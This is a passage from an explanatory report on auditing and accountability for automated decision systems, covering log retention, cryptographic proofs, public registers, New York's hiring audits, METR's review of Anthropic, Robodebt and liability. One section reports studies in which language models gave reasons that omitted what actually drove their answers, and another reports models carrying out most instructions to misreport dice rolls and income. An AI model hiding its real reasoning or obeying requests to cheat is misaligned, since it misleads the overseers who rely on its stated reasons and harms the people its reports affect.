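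Checking a system against its own log can also be circular. Fujitsu held Horizon's list of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. An office can reduce this risk by sending a copy of each record, at the moment of decision, to an archive that neither the office nor the vendor can edit.

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The French Uber drivers complained in 2020 and the regulator ruled in 2026, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them years before the ruling. But keeping them indefinitely would conflict with the GDPR, because the logs contain medical notes and bank data, and organisations must delete personal data they no longer need. A retention period that ends on the last date for an appeal or lawsuit would be easier to defend than a flat six months.

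### When a language model writes the reasons

The last row of the table is the least reliable when the system is a language model, because something other than the stated reasons may have produced the result.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions for models trained to reason step by step. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Those models date from early 2025, so an office would have to measure the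 rate for the models it uses.

An office should store a model's reasons as part of the output and test them separately. Suppose a draft ruling refuses a claim because the doctor's note was too vague. An auditor could replace the note with a clear one, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model ten times, since chance affects its answers. If the model still refuses the claim every time, the note's vagueness probably did not decide the case. The test works only on the model version that produced the draft, so the office needs a contract that stops the vendor from withdrawing old versions too soon.

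### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Some deployers have a good reason to keep a rule secret. If a tax agency published its method for choosing which returns to investigate, people would adjust their returns to avoid it. But a taxpayer who suspects that the agency singled them out then has no way to check. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed using cryptography to let the taxpayer check without seeing the rule. In the tax example, it would work like this:

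1. Before any returns arrive, the agency fixes its rule, attaches a long secret random number, and runs both through a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string, which is called a commitment.
2. When a return arrives, the agency makes a second commitment, this time to the data in that return.
3. The program applies the rule to the data and decides whether to investigate.
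4. The agency gives the taxpayer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces this result. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule.
5. The taxpayer, or an organisation acting for them, checks the proof with ordinary software.
6. If a court needs to see the rule, the agency hands it over privately with the random number. The court runs both through the formula and confirms that the string matches the one the agency published.

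The commitment works because nobody can calculate the rule from the string, and the agency cannot find a different rule that produces the same string. The random number stops outsiders from trying thousands of likely rules until one matches. If the agency also picks some returns by lottery, it has to commit to its source of random numbers too, or it could redraw until it got the name it wanted.

A simple example shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who sees colour can always tell him whether he swapped them. Someone who was guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After enough rounds, the man is convinced that the balls differ, without learning which is red.

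With this scheme, the taxpayer knows that the agency chose its rule in advance, did not change it for this case, and reported the program's result honestly, but not whether the rule is lawful or fair. Australia's employment department could have produced a valid proof for all 964 of its unlawful cancellations, because the program applied its outdated rule every time. The proof also does not show that the data are true. Michigan could have proved that it averaged each claimant's wages correctly, and the claimants would still have looked like fraudsters.

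A deployer can go a little further by proving facts about the rule itself. *Accountable Algorithms* (Balkinization, 2016), a law-blog summary of the proposal, recommends designing systems around "invariants", facts that hold for every input. A tax agency might prove that a person's recorded political donations can never affect the result. But the agency would have to think of the right invariant, and a rule that ignores donations may still use a postcode that predicts them.

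These proofs are easiest for short programs with fixed rules. For language models, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. In Nevada, such a proof could show that a draft came from the version the state had tested rather than a cheaper substitute. It would not show why the model produced that ruling. The method also requires much more computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a computing overhead of 70 to 95 times. An office could still use it on a small random sample of decisions.

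### What the public registers contain

People need to know that a system exists before they can ask for a record or a proof. Several governments now publish lists of their systems, and a few also publish an assessment of each system's likely effects.

Canada has the most detailed assessment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire before it uses a system to make, or help make, administrative decisions. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies to the system. Above 50 percent, the system reaches level III, where a person must make the final decision. But a department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions gets a 15 percent reduction in its risk score. A system that scores 56 percent would then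 fall to level II, where the decision may be fully automated.

The department answers both sets of questions itself, so a few generous answers could remove the requirement for a human decision. An expert has to review systems from level II upwards. The department also has to publish the results, which gives outsiders a chance to object if they know the system well enough to spot a generous answer.

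The American figures in the next table come from Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). The British count is from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and the Dutch figures are from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which surveyed central government. The Canadian comparison uses a list that Joanna Redden's team at Western University compiled from news reports, official documents and other sources.

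| Country | What public bodies publish | Count | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A scored impact assessment for each decision system | About 20 in spring 2024 | Redden's team found 303 automated tools in federal use |
| United Kingdom | A record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly | 33 in January 2025 | Publication had been compulsory for central departments for almost a year |
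| Netherlands | A description of each algorithm | About 5 percent of the 433 AI systems found in 2024 | The other 95 percent, and more than half of the 433 had no risk assessment |
| United States | An inventory of each agency's uses of AI | 3,611 in April 2026, of which 445 were "high-impact" | Leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people |

The counts are not comparable because each country lists different things. Many of Redden's 303 tools, for instance, would not have needed an assessment, since some made no decisions about people. In November 2025 Canada added a separate register of more than 400 AI systems, which is a better comparison for the American inventory.

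The American gap is serious for benefit claimants because an inventory limited to AI could omit systems like Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's payment software, which followed fixed rules. The listed entries may also be wrong. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

All these registers depend on public bodies reporting their own systems. New York City has the same weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit that found the city relied on its agencies to say which AI tools they used. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more tools, reporting them better, or both. An auditor could find out by comparing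 the register with the agencies' software invoices, which the finance office keeps for other reasons.

### New York City's hiring audits

Someone has to audit a system to find out whether it works, because a register entry doesn't show that. The value of the audit depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can examine, which standard applies, and who sees the result. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how each of these choices can weaken an audit. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

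New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that an employer using such a tool must obtain an independent audit every year, post a summary online, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The city has enforced these duties since July 2023.

The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company, but the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to report favorable findings.

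The auditor can work entirely from figures that the employer or vendor supplies. If an employer has too little data, the audit can use data from the vendor's other customers or test data, so a rejected applicant may read results that include none of that employer's decisions.

The audit standard is a single kind of ratio, called the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 men apply and the tool advances 300, or 30 percent, while 800 women apply and it advances 180, or 22.5 percent. The impact ratio for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The city's law requires the employer to publish the 0.75 ratio but does not forbid it from using the tool. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a program that chose applicants at random would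 score close to 1.

The public sees the audit's result as a table of ratios on the employer's website. The employer does not have to file the audit with the city.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for these tables as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer has to comply only if its tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. An employer that posts no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion, or may be ignoring the law. An employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, because a published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for anyone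 who wants to sue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, then examined the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 review called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases at the same companies. The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, and that applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them. People who don't know about a tool won't complain about it, so the shortage of complaints was not evidence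 that employers were complying.

Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more published ratios, but it won't change who picks the auditor or what the ratio measures.

### Why a random sample works

An auditor can also check the decisions themselves. The auditor draws cases at random from a complete list, collects the original documents, decides each case without looking at the program's answer, and then compares the two answers. The audit therefore doesn't depend on the program for its choice of cases or its evidence.

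If a share e of all decisions is wrong, each randomly chosen case has a chance of 1 − e of being right. The chance that a sample of n cases contains no errors at all is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a system makes errors in 1 percent of cases, an audit of 300 randomly chosen cases has a 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, chance of missing every error. It therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

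| True error rate | Chance that 100 cases show no error | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

A sample of 300 is about as informative for 10 million decisions as for 100,000, so this kind of audit takes about as much work for a large system as for a smaller one. If each case takes two hours to review, one person can review 300 in 15 forty-hour weeks.

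Auditors can detect a problem with a small sample more easily than they can measure how common it is. If 3 of the 300 decisions are wrong, the observed error rate is 1 percent, but the formula for planted errors gives a plausible range of about 0.3 to 2.9 percent. For an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that range means between 340 and 2,900 wrong decisions.

A random sample of cases can miss errors that fall on a small group. Suppose seasonal workers make 1 percent of claims, and the program gets 20 percent of theirs wrong but makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.2 percent, and a random sample of 300 cases would contain no errors more often than not. A random sample of 30 seasonal workers' cases would almost certainly contain at least one. The auditor has to suspect a problem with that group before sampling it separately, and complaints and appeals are a good way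 to learn which groups to check.

Only a random draw from the cases that were not flagged by the software or appealed can show how many mistakes remain among them. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and flags 500 as doubtful, and an auditor checks all 500 and finds 40 errors. The other 9,500 decisions might contain 60 errors or 600, and the auditor's report would be the same. Checking only appealed cases leaves the same gap, as the Medicare figures showed. Checking flagged cases is still a good way to correct mistakes, but auditors may be tempted to skip the random draw because they find more mistakes per hour in flagged and appealed cases.

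The auditor also needs to check that the list is complete. If the system produces the list, it may omit claims that people abandoned or that the system crashed while processing. Comparing the list with bank payments and posted letters would expose most of these gaps. Some decisions, such as a lender's refusals, have no original document that settles whether they were right.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

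An outside auditor can't do any of this without access. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, unusually deep access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The arrangement shows how internal data helps an auditor and what the public loses when the audited company controls publication, though it did not concern decisions about individuals.

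Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

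Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report changed what METR could find. In August, the public version had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the public version.

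Internal data also let METR discount staff estimates of how much AI sped up their work. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could describe the kinds of evidence, but readers can't check the main conclusion. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged companies may give it less access next time if it criticises redactions.

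The published evidence leaves much open to dispute. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 when the index included only Anthropic's models, and by 1.4 when it included every developer's models.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing them might add to the acceleration METR was measuring, but it doesn't explain why a forum that can keep secrets should not see them. Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked for the full report in November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026)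 asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The EU's Court of Justice had settled a similar conflict over credit scores this way, by having companies give disputed trade secrets to the court or regulator.

Anthropic has promised narrower redactions under another arrangement, which gives six METR researchers much the same access as its own risk staff. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company cannot block publication and can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators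 station inside large banks, although banks do not choose their examiners. Anthropic's terms are better than those for New York's hiring audits, except that the company still chooses its evaluators.

### The scrutable state

Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would make audits part of how American courts review government agencies. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for judges, legislators and the public to follow. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and proposes making government more "scrutable", so that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

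The proposal has three legal parts. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and this dossier would become part of the record that a court reviews. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when a software update amounts to a change in the rule the system applies, and the agency would have to go through a proper legal process before making such an update. Judges, who once deferred to an agency's expertise, would instead defer to it because it had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

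Nevada's tool shows how the trigger might work. Suppose Google replaces the model and the state runs 1,000 old appeals through both versions. If 3 outcomes change, the state might record this in the dossier and use the new model. If 80 change, mostly against people who resigned for health reasons, the new model is in effect applying a stricter rule on good cause, and claimants should have a chance to object before the state starts using it. Whether Caputo's trigger applies would depend on where the law sets the threshold between these two cases.

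Caputo argues that the scheme could burden agencies less than current procedures do, because one evaluation of a system can support thousands of decisions. Under current procedures, a recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments, and needed a 200-page preamble.

The same history suggests how the proposal could fail. By Caputo's account, earlier reforms also required records, reasons and disclosure, and each made particular decisions easier to review. But courts increasingly checked whether an agency had followed the procedure, because they couldn't judge the substance of its decisions, and the requirements accumulated and made government harder to understand. Model dossiers could easily become more paperwork. Caputo also cautions that scrutability is only a precondition for accountability, and that each field would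 need its own testing, monitoring and legal safeguards. Letting courts check whether decisions are actually right, he adds, depends on research that may not succeed.

A judge who defers to a weak audit gives a bad system legal protection. This could happen if agencies were allowed to choose their auditors and report a single ratio, much as under New York's hiring law. The risk is greater if AI carries out the audit, or helps the judge read it, and makes the same mistakes as the agency's system. A judge could reasonably refuse to defer unless the audit included a random sample of cases that people had decided from the original documents.

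The trigger also misses changes in the law, because it responds only to changes in the software. In Australia, Parliament changed the law and the software stayed the same. An agency would need a second trigger requiring it to re-examine each program whenever the law behind it changed.

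## Who is made to answer: liability, regulators and courts

An audit may show that a program refuses valid claims, but someone still has to accept responsibility, correct the decisions and pay for the harm.

Suppose a county uses a vendor's program to screen applications for housing aid, and a mother loses her flat after she is wrongly refused. The employee who signed the letter says the program marked her as ineligible. The county says it bought a tested product from specialists. The vendor says the software followed the county's settings, and points to a contract that makes the county responsible for every decision. But the county chose those settings on the vendor's advice, and the employee had four minutes to review the file. All of these statements can be true, and the mother could not be very confident of winning a lawsuit against any of the three.

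### Three accounts of missing responsibility

Davies, an economist who once regulated banks, calls an arrangement of this kind an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine*. The term means a system that produces decisions no identifiable person owns. Working Library's *Unaccountability machine*, a reader's notes on the book, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later arrives to find the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done. According to Davies, a sink works only if the response of the person affected cannot change how the system runs.

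Davies set out to condemn all such sinks but changed his mind about some. In Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he explains that a modern economy could not run if individuals personally owned every decision, and that people want a judge to apply written law instead of personal preference. By this reasoning, a benefit rule that clerks can't bend becomes harmful when nobody with the power to change it learns what it does to people.

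Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe something closer to deceit. In their opening example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of those who teach it. The head appoints a committee of people who already want it gone, then tells the protesters that the committee decided. On their definition, someone launders their agency if they

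1. are morally responsible for some matter
2. give a process, person or machine a part in causing what happens
3. present it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable
4. thereby hide how much they themselves caused
5. and so fail to account properly for the result.

Without the fifth condition, every act of delegation would look suspicious. A head who uses a committee because they believe in shared government, even if they guess how it will vote, can explain that choice honestly and is not laundering anything.

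Houston's school district met all five conditions, according to Rubel and colleagues. It dismissed teachers over scores from a program called EVAAS, which used pupils' test results. Nobody could check one teacher's score without recalculating everyone's. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but this did not show how much a particular teacher had contributed to that progress, so it did not explain to dismissed teachers why they had lost their jobs.

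Rubel and colleagues do not fault the Wisconsin courts in the Loomis case, because the trial judge gave independent reasons for the sentence and the state's supreme court required other judges to do the same. Green saw the ruling as a way to excuse a doubtful score. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may have supplied the reasons afterwards, in which case the account was incomplete in a way no outsider could detect.

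Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but they had worked from bad information in a control room they had not designed, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks.

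A benefits employee whose quota leaves no time to read each case is still responsible for the decisions, and so are some doctors. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that physicians at Cigna, an American health insurer, used a claim-review system to deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A doctor was formally responsible for each denial but could not have read the patient's file in that time.

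In an accountability sink, nobody gets the blame, and this can happen without anyone planning it. In agency laundering, a responsible person or organisation uses the process to avoid explaining itself, although Rubel and colleagues leave open whether this can happen by accident. In a moral crumple zone, somebody gets the blame but had too little control to deserve it. These three problems need different remedies. A complaints line that reaches the rule's author would help with the hotel but not with Houston, where the district knew about the complaints. Punishing a Cigna doctor would leave the batches in place.

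### Does delegating to a machine make people cheat?

Agency laundering would be a greater danger if people cheated more when a machine did it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

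In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Of those who used the program, some wrote a rule for each possible roll, some chose one of three sets of example reports to train it, and some set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
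| By writing a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without mentioning the lie they would have to spell out in a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6".

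In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from the model than from the human. In this study, which used a dice task, and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 percent of such instructions in the dice task and 60 percent in the tax task. Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong had only a limited effect on most of them. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction worked best.

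The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more or less often. A person who cheats for 25 cents is also in a very different position from a minister with a budget to meet. But the dial resembles the way ministers and executives set targets for savings and leave the method to others. The results therefore support making leaders approve the rule as well as the goal, because a written rule leaves a record of what they asked for. They also suggest that replacing staff with software removes people who might have refused.

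### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a savings target of about A$1.7 billion in the 2015 budget. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program did not need machine learning, and its main fault was in an arithmetic calculation.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only the total for a year or a period of employment. When someone could not supply old payslips, the program spread the total evenly, much as Michigan's unemployment agency did with quarterly wages. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and then lost his job. For the other 13 fortnights he truthfully reported no income and received an unemployment benefit of A$529, roughly the 2016 rate. His annual pay of A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, becomes A$1,000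 in each. The benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for every dollar above that, so the program would reduce his benefit by

0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60

a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights he appears to owe A$6,793.80, although he received exactly what the law allowed. The 10 percent recovery fee that the department often added would bring this to A$7,473.

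The law required the government to prove a debt, but in practice the man had to disprove it with payslips that might be several years old. Early letters left out the phone number of the team that handled these cases.

Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 mentioned that the law might have to change, but the proposal to cabinet stated that no change was necessary. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and since the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants never learned of his rulings. A law firm reached the same conclusion in 2018, and the department left the firm's advice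 in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it was unlawful and as Deanna Amato's case was about to end in her favour.

By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, which it later refunded or agreed to refund. The first class action added A$112 million in compensation. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents, called the scheme "crude and cruel". SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, reports that the first settlement had not taken account of what the commission uncovered, and that lawyers successfully appealed. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of about A$3,800 each.

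In September 2026 the government proposed exempting these robodebt compensation payments from tax and from the income test for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the payments could have counted as income and reduced recipients' benefits. Parliament passed it within eight days (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)).

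Money could not repair all the harm. The judge particularly thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, who had each lost a son to suicide after the government claimed a debt from him.

The officials and ministers involved lost much less. The royal commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. He left parliament in 2024 at a time of his own choosing. In September 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme. The royal commission had referred six people to the national anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate them. It changed its decision in February 2025, after a watchdog criticised how its commissioner had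 handled a conflict of interest.

Robodebt was only partly an accountability sink, because investigators eventually identified who had received which warning and when. But this took a royal commission, and by the time it reported, many of those people could no longer be disciplined by any employer.

### Australia's slow reform

To prevent a repetition, the royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and a new or expanded body to audit them (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). The government accepted the recommendation to consider a framework. A year after the report, the employment department was still cancelling job seekers' payments with software that did not match the law.

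In July 2026 six ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. One priority, under the Attorney-General, is to "develop a framework" to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The document gives no date and mentions no bill. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, pointed out that the royal commission had recommended this three years earlier.

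On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks parliament, the bill includes a risk assessment before an agency automates, notice and an explanation for the person affected, a public register, and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. With some exceptions, it would also stop agencies from automating decisions that the law leaves to somebody's discretion. That rule targets faults like the payment cancellations, where "may" had replaced "must". In Robodebt, officials used averaging even though it was already unlawful, so the audits would have mattered more than the discretion rule, provided that the Ombudsman could see the legal advice. Bills from outside the government seldom pass without its support.

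### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands punished its politicians faster. For years its tax authority demanded that families repay their entire childcare benefit over small mistakes in their claims, such as a missing signature. For many families this came to tens of thousands of euros. A program scored claims for risk and raised the score if the claimant was not a Dutch national. Officials then examined the high-scoring claims, often without knowing why the program had picked them.

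The courts also failed these parents. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so a parent could get a full hearing and still lose. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and faulted the tax authority, ministers, parliament and judges.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. His party won the election, and he led the next government. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but years later many were still waiting for a full settlement. Prosecutors had declined to investigate the tax authority, partly because the Dutch state has immunity from prosecution for its official tasks.

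### Vendors in court

Companies can't resign as a government can, so the pressure on them comes mainly from courts and regulators. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of employers, is testing whether a vendor can be held liable for decisions its customers make.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it makes no hiring decisions and that its customers control the process.

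In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to continue. American anti-discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that Workday might be one because employers might have handed it a traditional part of their own job, rejecting applicants. If the law covered human recruiters but not software that did the same work, employers could avoid the law by automating. In May 2025 she provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 whom the tools had turned away since September 2020. Workday told the court that its software had handled 1.1 billion rejections in that period. In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

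These rulings matter because they suggest that a vendor may not be able to end a case just by saying its customers are responsible. They did not decide whether the software discriminates. Suing the vendor can also produce better evidence, since each employer sees only its own applicants, while the vendor's records could reveal a pattern across employers. Workday would still have a good defence if employers chose the criteria that caused the difference in outcomes.

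European product law gives less help. A directive that EU countries must adopt by 9 December 2026 makes software producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a person who wrongly lost a loan or a job could not use it. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault.

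In public services, people can find the agency that deploys a system more easily than the vendor that supplied it. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should answer for their vendors' AI as well as their own. The mother who lost her flat could then sue the county, and the county could use its lawyers and its copy of the contract to pursue the vendor.

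### Directors and the Federal Trade Commission

Company directors can also be personally liable. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks and must not ignore warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety. A shareholder could make the same argument against the directors of a company that sells automated claims decisions if the board never receives an error rate.

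Such cases are hard to win because the shareholder has to show bad faith. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's directors settled a lawsuit over their supervision of the plane for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim or shareholder to sue. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was also demanding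 testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC is relying on its existing power to enforce a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a new AI law. A company can violate the ban by promising customers a safeguard and quietly removing it. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this broad ban. It usually obtains an order instead, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Because the power protects consumers, it would do little for someone whom a government office refused with the help of the same model.

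### When a penalty deters

Since the work of the economist Gary Becker in the 1960s, economists have compared a penalty with the gain from breaking the rule. If p is the chance of being caught, F the total penalty and G what the company gains by automating without safeguards, a company that cares only about money will add the safeguards if

p × F > G

Suppose an insurer's software refuses 100,000 claims a year, and a proper human review costs €40 per refusal. Skipping the reviews saves €4 million a year, or €20 million over five years.

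| Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | More than the €20 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €100 million | €5 million | No |
| 25% | €100 million | €25 million | Yes |
| 5% | €500 million | €25 million | Yes |
| 5%, with payment eight years later | €500 million | €13.5 million in today's money | No |

The last row assumes that the insurer can earn 8 percent a year on the money while it waits. By this calculation, even a company that faced a possible fine as large as Uber's €825 million, but put the risk at 5 percent, would weigh its savings against an expected fine of about €41 million, or less if the case was likely to be slow.

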